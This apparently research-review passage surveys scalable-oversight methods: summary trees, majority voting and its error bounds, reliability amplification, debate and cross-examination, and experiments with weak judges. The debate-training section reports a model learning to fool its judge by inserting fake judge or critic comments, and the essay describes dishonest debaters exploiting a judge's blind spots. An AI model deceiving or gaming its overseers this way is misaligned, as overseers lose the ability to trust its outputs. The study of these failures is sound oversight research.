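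*Recursive Language Models* helps separate the benefit of access to the source text from the benefit of extra layers. On questions about 1,000 documents, an agent that repeatedly summarised what it had read answered 70.5% correctly. GPT-5 answered 88.0% correctly when it could search the stored text with code but could not call other models. Adding one layer of calls raised this to 91.3%, and a second and third layer added almost nothing. The summarising agent used a weaker model for its summaries, so the gap between 70.5% and 88.0% somewhat overstates the benefit of access to the source.

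| Model and task | No calls to other models | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, questions about 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting entries | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |

More depth helped GPT-5 when the task required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list, though that test had only 20 questions. The weaker Qwen3-Coder did worse on average with more depth, because it often made errors in its code, and so did the calls below it.

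Access to the source text doesn't prevent errors if the system fails to check it when a summary is inadequate. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a system that answered only from summaries got 24.5% of 1,540 questions wrong, often because the summary had dropped a detail or made it vague, such as by turning "Sweden" into "her home country". A router that could send questions back to the raw text did so for 72% of these failures and missed the rest. Many answers remained wrong even after the system had consulted the raw text.

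The overseer also has to know where to look. In *Semantic Compression Trees* (2026), a search started from one- or two-sentence summaries of whole papers and worked downwards. It chose the wrong paper for four questions in five, and further searching could not correct the mistake. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) used a hierarchy to find passages of the original text, with more success. On shorter articles, this method matched the accuracy of reading the full text, with 81.0% of answers correct, while reading only about a quarter of it. On whole novels, it did no better than an ordinary search.

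When access to the source works, it gives each layer fresh evidence, so a layer may catch errors that the one below missed. If the upper layers see only the summary beneath them, they are unlikely to catch a plausible falsehood that gets past the first check.

Such checks need not take long. As Wu and colleagues point out, a person can trace a single claim in the final summary down the tree to the original text. In a typical book, that means reading three lower summaries and one passage. For 20 claims, the passages would take about 50 minutes to read, plus time for the summaries along the way, compared with 12 hours for the whole book. Another layer would add one summary to each path. But tracing finds only false claims, because an omission leaves nothing to trace. To find an omission, a person must search the parts of the book that the summary doesn't mention.

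## Repeating and voting at each step

An upper layer that can consult the original text is better able to catch mistakes made by lower layers. Putting each question to several copies of an overseer and taking the majority answer can reduce the number of mistakes made. In the tree of 1,365 calls with a 1% error rate, the chance of no mistakes was about one in a million. If three copies answered every question independently, the majority would be wrong only 0.03% of the time, and the chance of no wrong majority answers in the whole tree would rise to 67%. With five copies it would be 98.7%. Using five copies takes five times as much work but adds hardly any waiting, because they can answer at the same time.

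### How many votes a long task needs

Voting works even with overseers who are only somewhat better than chance. Suppose that an overseer who compares a good answer with a bad one picks the good one with probability 1/2 + σ, and that r overseers vote independently, where r is odd. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, use a standard bound on averages, Hoeffding's inequality, to show that the majority picks the bad answer with probability at most

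e^(−2rσ²).

To keep the risk of any error in n steps below δ, the union bound allows each step a risk of δ/n. That requires

r ≥ ln(n/δ)/(2σ²)

votes per step. Take σ = 0.2, so that each vote is right 70% of the time, and δ = 1%. A task of 1,000 steps then needs about 145 votes per step, and a task of 1,000,000 steps about 231. Making the task a thousand times longer multiplies the votes per step by only 1.6. The bound is cautious, and an exact calculation gives about 105 and 181.

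The formula also shows how the number of votes needed per call depends on depth. The number of calls in a tree grows roughly as b^d, so its logarithm grows in proportion to d. With b = 4 and σ = 0.2, each extra layer requires about 17 more votes on every call, a small increase compared with the fourfold growth of the tree itself.

The accuracy of each vote affects r much more than the length of the task does, because r grows with 1/σ². If votes were right 55% of the time instead of 70%, the 1,000-step task would need about 2,300 votes per step.

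Each layer also has to vote on its answer before passing it up. If each step is right 99% of the time, a run of 1,000 steps is entirely right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so voting on finished runs is hopeless. Once a wrong sub-answer reaches a parent, every copy of the parent receives it, so voting there reduces the parent's own errors (the ε in the simple error model) but does little about errors inherited from below.

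### Computing with unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in the 1950s for computers built from components that sometimes fail. His scheme, which *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) outlines, runs several copies of a computation side by side and compares them with majority gates, which output whichever value most of their inputs have. Stages of computing alternate with stages of error correction, and later constructions kept this pattern, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023).

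The majority gates are unreliable too, so voting adds errors as well as removing them. Suppose each gate has three inputs, each input is wrong with probability η, and the gate itself fails with probability ε. If all these errors are independent, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε = 1%, inputs that are wrong 10% of the time give outputs that are wrong 3.7% of the time, and further rounds bring the error rate down to just over 1%. With ε = 20%, the error rate rises from 10% to 22%, then to 27% and 31%, and continues towards 50%.

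A threshold lies between these cases. Von Neumann found that reliable computation is possible if three-input majority gates fail less than 0.73% of the time. Hajek and Weller later showed that the exact limit for three-input gates is one in six. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that the limit for two-input gates is about 8.9%. The exact limits apply to formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. A tree of overseers has the same shape if nobody reuses a sub-answer.

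Below the threshold, redundancy requires a modest number of extra gates and some extra time, because the correcting gates make every path longer (*Noisy Random Boolean Formulae*, 2010). Above it, redundancy can't make the computation reliable. Unger's proof tracks how strongly the output depends on one chosen input. On average, each gate weakens that dependence, so it shrinks exponentially with depth. A formula this noisy can only compute functions of a limited number of inputs, however many gates it has.

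Oversight by AI models can avoid part of this difficulty because an ordinary program can count votes without mistakes. With two possible answers, voting then needs only voters who are right more than half the time. The thresholds are a closer analogy when a model has to merge the answers, such as when they are paragraphs of advice. In either case, the theory assumes that the parts fail independently.

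### Which questions need the extra votes

The logarithm in the vote formula comes from requiring every answer to be right. Ben-David, Göös and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Amplification Necessary for Composition in Randomized Query Complexity?*, studied when a procedure can avoid this logarithm. In one version, the procedure must compute something from n yes-or-no answers, and each query may return the wrong answer up to a third of the time. Repeating every query about log n times and taking the majority is always enough.

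Sometimes no method can use far fewer queries than repeating and voting at each step. Finding whether the number of yeses among n answers is odd or even takes on the order of n log n queries, and a change to any one answer changes the result. Finding whether most answers are yes also takes on the order of n log n. Checking whether there is at least one yes takes only on the order of n queries, intuitively because the procedure can check every item briefly and return only to those that seemed positive.

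Repetition also takes little work when a single try can find conclusive evidence. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, a quarter of the positions in a long list are marked, all in the same half, and the task is to say which half. Finding one marked position gives the answer, and a random search takes four tries on average to find one.

An overseer looking for one fatal flaw may therefore need far fewer repeats than one who has to combine a thousand judgments into a total. If anyone can recognise the flaw once somebody points to it, the overseer doesn't need a vote.

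### When there is no single right answer

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 as a companion to amplification. If one copy's failure makes the whole team fail, repeated rounds of amplification would soon make failure nearly certain, so he wanted a step to bring the error rate back down.

In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The system then picks at random among the most popular proposals. If each copy has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance of two bad copies is only about 3ε². The chance of one bad copy is about 3ε, and picking at random from all three proposals would then choose the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would be about ε, the same as for a single copy. Any improvement has to come from the good copies' ability to recognise good proposals.

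This is harder than comparing the outputs of computer circuits, because good advice can take many forms. Christiano imagines 99 acceptable answers and one bad one. If the copies can't tell which is bad, the risk of choosing it stays at 1% however many take part. Sunkaraneni and colleagues similarly prove that when the options look alike to the judge, drawing more samples gives it no information about which one to avoid.

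When a task needs a long plan, three copies may each propose the first step of a different one. Choosing one step commits the group to a plan that only the copy that proposed it fully understands. If that copy fails later, the others can't carry on, so the copies need to agree on shared notes that any of them could use. Christiano also assumes that the copies have roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that was much cleverer than the others could make the vote favour whichever of the two good proposals was more likely to fail.

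The discussion takes up time that the copies could have spent on the task, so the system becomes more reliable but less capable. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification adds capability Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification removes capability Δ and divides the error rate by R. Alternating the two makes progress on both if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The capability gained for each unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability given up to restore that unit. Christiano thought this plausible but far from certain.

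One reader pointed out that every kind of voting makes errors more likely on questions the copies usually get wrong. When each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote among 145 is wrong about 99% of the time.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested repetition on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks graded by hidden tests. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt. When it made eight separate attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of the tasks, but the system had to choose one of the attempts without seeing the hidden tests.

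The model first judged each repair individually in several calls, and the system dropped any repair with no favourable votes. In further calls, the model compared the remaining repairs in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and a repair won only if the model preferred it both times. Choosing the repair with the most wins solved 76.4% of the tasks, recovering 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

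On 89% of the unsolved tasks, none of the eight repairs was correct, so no voting method could have picked a correct one. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with a correct repair only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

The table shows the estimated cost per task when the system only compares pairs, including about $0.90 for making the eight repairs.

| Votes per pair, in each order | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
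|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | $0.90 | 68.4% |
| 1 | $0.97 | 75.5% |
| 3 | $1.10 | 76.2% |
| 5 | $1.24 | 76.2% |
| 15 | $1.85 | 75.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, reportedly scored 76.4% at $1.05 per task. Repetition therefore let a small model match it at a similar price, though the two costs aren't strictly comparable. Judging can also use most of the tokens, as it did on two sets of mathematics problems, where it used 98%.

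Fifteen votes did no better than three, although they should have done clearly better if the votes were independent and each was more likely right than wrong. A perfect choice of repair would still have solved another three tasks in a hundred. On those tasks, the model probably votes for the wrong repair consistently, so adding votes doesn't help.

For a task with up to L steps, Sunkaraneni and colleagues bound the chance of failure by

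L·(B + R + k²·e^(−βm − 2rσ²)).

Here k is the number of candidates at each step, m is the number of separate checks on each candidate, and β is the chance that one check rejects a bad candidate. R is the chance that the model could have produced a good candidate but didn't, and it shrinks as k grows. B is the chance of a blind spot, where the model would never produce a good candidate. The steps may depend on one another in any way, but repeated checks and votes within a step must be independent.

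No amount of voting reduces B. If B is one in a thousand, the bound reaches 1 at 1,000 steps and guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that checks never reject a good candidate. If they sometimes do, each extra check is another chance to reject the right answer. The experiments mostly tested the choice between finished answers, so they don't show how well voting works over a long chain of steps.

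The selector did poorly in some other tests. With repairs by the model Gemma-4-31B, comparing pairs solved 61.0% of the tasks, while taking the shortest repair solved 62.8%. On CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence containing certain words, the committee of judges lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The judges' preferences apparently didn't match the requirement that every word appear.

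### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports the longest test of voting at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, made a new call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, for each move. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and the rules, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

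MAKER doesn't fix the number of votes in advance. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer in the running, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This takes fewer votes on average because easy steps finish early. With p = 0.7, the 1,000-step and 1,000,000-step tasks from the earlier example need leads of 14 and 22 votes. Reaching those leads takes an average of about 35 and 55 votes per step, compared with 145 and 231 under the fixed scheme.

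GPT-4.1-mini was right far more than 70% of the time, with errors on the order of one move in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of two votes would leave about one wrong move in a million, and a lead of three about one in a billion. MAKER used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

When each call makes a single move, the total cost of s steps grows in proportion to s·ln s, while waiting time grows only in proportion to s if the votes run in parallel. If each call makes several moves, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because separate answers rarely agree on the entire sequence.

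The votes' errors were somewhat correlated. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs never erred on the same step, but over the full million steps, the first two votes were both wrong noticeably more often than chance would explain. Shared errors were most common when the system accepted very long answers or tried to repair badly formatted ones. MAKER discarded such answers and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors.

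One step still needed 18 votes. In the sample answers from that step, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved the wrong one. Two of these answers gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so they counted as separate answers, which split the votes for that move.

Every call in MAKER also received a complete strategy: move the smallest disk clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. This strategy gave each step exactly one right answer, and a short description of the position contained everything the next call needed. The experiment therefore tested whether models could follow instructions over a very long series of steps, not whether they could work out what to do. Its designers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle.

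In a smaller trial, the models also chose how to split the work. They broke multiplications into simpler problems and voted on how to split them, on the answer to each part and on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved all of the five-digit multiplications and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But voting on how to split a question doesn't answer Wentworth's objection to amplification, because every copy may overlook the same sub-question.

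### Votes that fail together

Two models with the same average accuracy can benefit very differently from voting. A model that is right 70% of the time on every question would hardly ever err with enough votes. Another model might also average 70%, but by being right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A large majority vote would be wrong on almost all of that last quarter. The first few votes would lower the error rate from 30% to nearly 25%, and further votes would barely help. Gains from voting on SWE-bench levelled off similarly after three votes.

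Using different models as voters helps less than one might hope. For r voters whose errors have a correlation c with one another, the average vote varies as much as it would with

r/(1 + (r − 1)·c)

independent voters. However large r becomes, this never exceeds 1/c. With the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families, a panel of any size is worth fewer than four independent voters by this measure. With the 0.77 found among leading models in forecasting, it is worth about 1.3. The formula describes random variation, not the exact chance of a wrong majority, but it shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a larger panel.

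A judge may also be lenient towards mistakes that it would make itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how much more often pairs of models gave the same answer, right or wrong, than would be expected by chance given their accuracy. Nine models then judged, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

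These models date from 2024, and much more capable ones now exist. But more capable models seem to share more of their mistakes, so there is little reason to think the problem has gone away.

Giving the judge new information can raise its edge, which extra votes cannot do. Sunkaraneni and colleagues first showed a judge only the reported fault and the proposed repairs, then gave it access to the software project as well, using the same set of repairs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. Its average edge σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. If those average edges held for every comparison and the votes were independent, a 1,000-step task would need about 710 votes per step instead of about 3,600. However, each judgment took considerably longer because the judge had more to read.

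An exact check is better still. On Blocksworld, a set of block-rearranging puzzles, a simple program that tests whether a plan works solved 99.0% of the tasks by choosing among five plans. The committee of model judges matched that rate but used about six times as many tokens.

Such a program can't always judge the intermediate steps. Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the example of a logic puzzle solved one value at a time. Anyone can quickly check a completed solution, but deciding whether a half-filled puzzle can still be completed may be as hard as solving it. An overseer who votes on each step may therefore have no easy way to tell a good step from a bad one.

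## Debate: how much the judge must read

Debate is meant to let the judge check only one step of the work, whereas voting at each step requires somebody to judge every step. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, who picks a winner. The hope is that the debaters will do nearly all the work of finding where the judge should look.

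### One path through the argument

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge then decides which debater said the most useful true things; that debater wins and the other loses.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Alice loses if she has no answer to that, or if she changes her own answer to Hawaii halfway through. Neither debater lists the beaches of Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska.

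The possible points and replies form a tree too large for the judge to read in full, and a debate follows one path down it. That path is useful only if it leads to the problem, and Bob has a reason to make sure it does. This relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

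The path can be short even when the full argument is long. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^20, or 1,048,576. If Alice says 82,026 when the right answer is 82,025, she must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one will be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 1,000,001 is prime. The judge checks 20 sums and tests one number, whereas counting the primes one by one would mean testing over a million numbers.

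### What DEBATE = PSPACE means

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm to find out which questions debate could settle in principle. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system may present a solution, the judge can also handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Letting an opponent reply allows the judge to handle harder problems, and further turns are thought to add more.

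If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debates with a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE and no others, a result written as DEBATE = PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play and predicting the state of a simulated physical system after an exponential number of steps.

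The result assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters play optimally, finding a winning statement whenever one exists, no matter how much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one may build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw, a problem discussed in the next section.

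Even with perfect debaters, the result only loosely limits the judge's workload. A polynomial-time judge may read the whole transcript, and a workload that grows with the cube of the question's length still counts as polynomial.

### Counting what the judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, directly measure how much the judge must read. They consider yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and together they write a transcript. The judge can read any bit of the input or the transcript, and can choose each one based on the bits already read.

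The *debate query complexity* of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. This requires rules under which the honest debater can win on every input, whatever the opponent does. The measure excludes the length of the transcript and the effort of writing it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound this number using circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output.

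The debate query complexity is at most the circuit's depth plus 1. Suppose the last gate is an AND and Alice says the output is 0. If she is right, at least one of the gate's inputs is 0, and she points to it. If that input comes from an OR gate, both of the OR gate's inputs must be 0 for Alice to be right, so Bob points to one that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one choice per level and then the final bit.

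This works well for shallow circuits, but the judge would have to read 1,025 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 1,024 levels. With *cross-examination*, the amount the judge must read depends on the logarithm of the circuit's size, not on its depth.

### Checking one gate in a million

In cross-examination, Alice again defends the answer 0:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
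2. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final output, he can simply point to that.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, the value Alice gave for it, and the values of its two inputs, and checks them against the rule for that gate.

Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more, which gives a total of

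log₂ s + 3.

If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true value of every gate, and Bob will have no fault to name. If the true output is 1, Alice can make it look like 0 only by writing at least one value that doesn't follow from its gate's inputs, and Bob can name that gate. If every value did follow, the gates nearest the input would be right, because the judge can look up the input bits. The gates that depend on them would be right too, and so on up to the output, which would be 1.

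Bob has to find a gate where an error starts, meaning its value is false but its inputs are true. If he names a gate whose inputs are also false, its value may still follow from them, and the judge would then side with Alice.

For a circuit with 2^20 gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 values and the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to what the judge reads. The table compares the two methods on a shallow circuit and a deep one, each with about 2^20 gates.

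| Depth of circuit | Method | Bits the judge reads | Bits the debaters write | Turns in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Follow one path | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | Cross-examination | 23 | over 1 million | 2 |
| 1,024 | Follow one path | 1,025 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1,024 | Cross-examination | 23 | over 1 million | 2 |

Cross-examination moves work from the judge to the debaters. As the computation gets larger, the judge reads hardly any more, but the amount Alice writes grows in proportion to its size. Following only one path through the computation avoids that writing, but the debaters still have to do the computing because they need the gates' values to choose their moves well. A debate with two turns can still be slow, since the first turn contains the entire computation.

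This is usually a good trade because human attention is scarcer and most of the work happens during training. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained system can state its answer without holding the debate, and that a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the training debates.

### Why about log n bits is the minimum

For some questions, changing any one bit of the input can sometimes change the answer. The judge must then read each of the n bits in at least some debates. A judge who reads ℓ bits per debate, choosing each based on those already read, can read fewer than 2^ℓ different bits across all possible debates. So ℓ must be at least log₂ n, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Choosing bits at random hardly helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a judge, even if allowed to be wrong a third of the time, still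 needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

Their main theorem is that every problem debate can efficiently decide needs only O(log n) queries, meaning at most some constant times log n. In the proof, any polynomial-time judge can be written as a circuit with at most about n^c gates, for some constant c. After the debate, Alice writes out this judge's whole computation of the verdict, and Bob names a faulty gate. The new judge checks only that gate, which requires reading about c·log₂ n + 3 bits.

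The theorem also holds in reverse. If a judge reads only O(log n) bits, it could only ever look at polynomially many places in the transcript. The debaters can leave out the rest, and the judge's rules fit into a table of polynomial size. Strictly, the problems with O(log n) queries form the class PSPACE/poly, where the judge can use a fixed table of this kind for each input length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum, and their own bound is often higher. If the original judge's procedure needs n² gates, where n is the input length, the bound is 43 bits, and for n³ gates it is 63. Both are still tiny. It would also be hard to prove that much more is ever necessary. Showing that a problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 queries would imply that its circuits need at least 8n gates,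 whereas the best lower bound they cite is about 5n.

The number of bits is a poor guide to human effort, though. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are only used to specify where to look. A person judging an argument in ordinary language would have to assess one inference together with the claims it rests on, which could take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon. Somebody would also have to write the argument so that each step can be judged from the claims it directly rests on, and it isn't obvious that arguments about policy or ethics can take that form.

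### When the judge gets the step wrong

A judge is much more likely to make a mistake when checking a step in an ordinary argument than when checking a logic gate. Suppose first that the judge misjudges 1% of steps at random. The verdict depends on a single check, so the risk of a wrong verdict is about 1% whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million. A judge who checked all 2^20 steps would make about 10,000 mistakes.

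Misreading the bits themselves would be a little worse. If the judge has a 1% chance of misreading each bit, it has a 21% chance of making at least one mistake in 23 bits. Reading each bit three times and taking the majority would lower this to 0.7%.

Consistent mistakes are far more dangerous, because the debaters can look for them. Suppose that the judge always misjudges a certain kind of step, which makes up a share φ of all steps. If such steps are scattered at random, the chance that an argument with s steps contains at least one is roughly

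1 − e^(−φs).

With φ at one in 100,000, a random check would almost never hit such a step. But an argument with 2^20 steps contains about ten on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. A dishonest Bob needs only one to make a sound argument look faulty. A dishonest Alice could use the same weakness by choosing a false step that the judge will accept.

When a judge makes consistent mistakes, the risk of error grows with the number of steps in the whole argument, as in the union bound for a full tree, even though the judge reads only one path. Voting doesn't help, as with other shared errors. The proofs about judges who are sometimes wrong cover those who choose at random what to read, but not those with a lasting misconception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list language-model judges and judgments that depend on human values among their open problems.

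A few correct checks can also mislead. If a judge can look up only one or two facts and uses a look-up on a true but irrelevant statement, it may give undeserved credit to the debater who made that statement, which could be worse than checking nothing.

### Early experiments with judges

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When two debaters chose the pixels, it recognised 88.9% from six and 85.2% from four. A judge can therefore be fairly accurate with very little evidence if opposing debaters select it, although these debaters couldn't lie about what a pixel showed.

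Later experiments used stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. According to Quanta Magazine, judge models in an experiment by an Anthropic group were right 76% of the time after watching persuasive debaters, and 54% without debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also tested human judges. Their errors were fewer and their confidence matched their accuracy better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also presents debate as promising, but says that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge to follow.

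Tests that hide a text from the judge make debate look better, because the debaters can help just by quoting the relevant passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The study used nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when there was a hidden text and otherwise brought little or no benefit.

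Debate had a clearer advantage over consultancy when the debater or consultant could choose which answer to defend. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, but a debater had less success arguing for a wrong answer. Stronger debaters also made the judge more accurate.

### Critics for weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a simpler form of debate. One model proposes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with known answers. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions.

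Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no difference for the other two pairs. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more right ones.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics. The table shows the scores when the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with a consultant's speeches, the solution with the critic's opening statement, and the full debate.

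| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
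| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

By their count, debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases. But consultancy often did worse than showing the judge the solution alone, because the consultant talked the judge into agreeing. Debate clearly beat the solution alone in only four cases. The maths result for gpt-oss no longer counts as a gain, because full debate scored 0.746 and the solution alone scored 0.750.

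Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge must be above a certain level of capability, which depends on the task, to benefit from a critic. The critic must also be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. The judges that didn't benefit mostly summarised the arguments, and they made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Among the correct verdicts reviewed on code tasks, gpt-oss-20B had verified solutions in 67–82% under consultancy, but in only 16–31% when a critic took part.

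This threshold isn't simply the ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but gained a lot from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. The threshold is still a rough hypothesis because it is based on so few pairs of models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which treats debate as a rated game, also found that judges improve with general capability.

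Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. In the original five pairs, the judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge simply accepting the verdicts of a better classifier. If so, the judge is only as trustworthy as its critic, and this critic had no incentive to deceive. One commenter objected that the set-up was just a more complicated grader, since nobody had to argue for a false claim.

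### Training against the judge

Debate is meant as a training method, so the judge has to withstand a model that is learning to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model played both Alice, who solved each problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

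Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. She inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later fall matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

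The experiment also suggests that a judge can read too much. In early trials with no limit on length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. The team capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

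Training with debate took longer because only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems, and because the team had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable. Given the correct labels, Bob quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

### More rounds are not more depth

An extra round of argument gives the judge more to read, often without any benefit. The number of turns had little effect in the 2024 experiments on nine tasks. Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. In the training study, a rebuttal from Alice added nothing with the ordinary judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its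 reply to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost the same as with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

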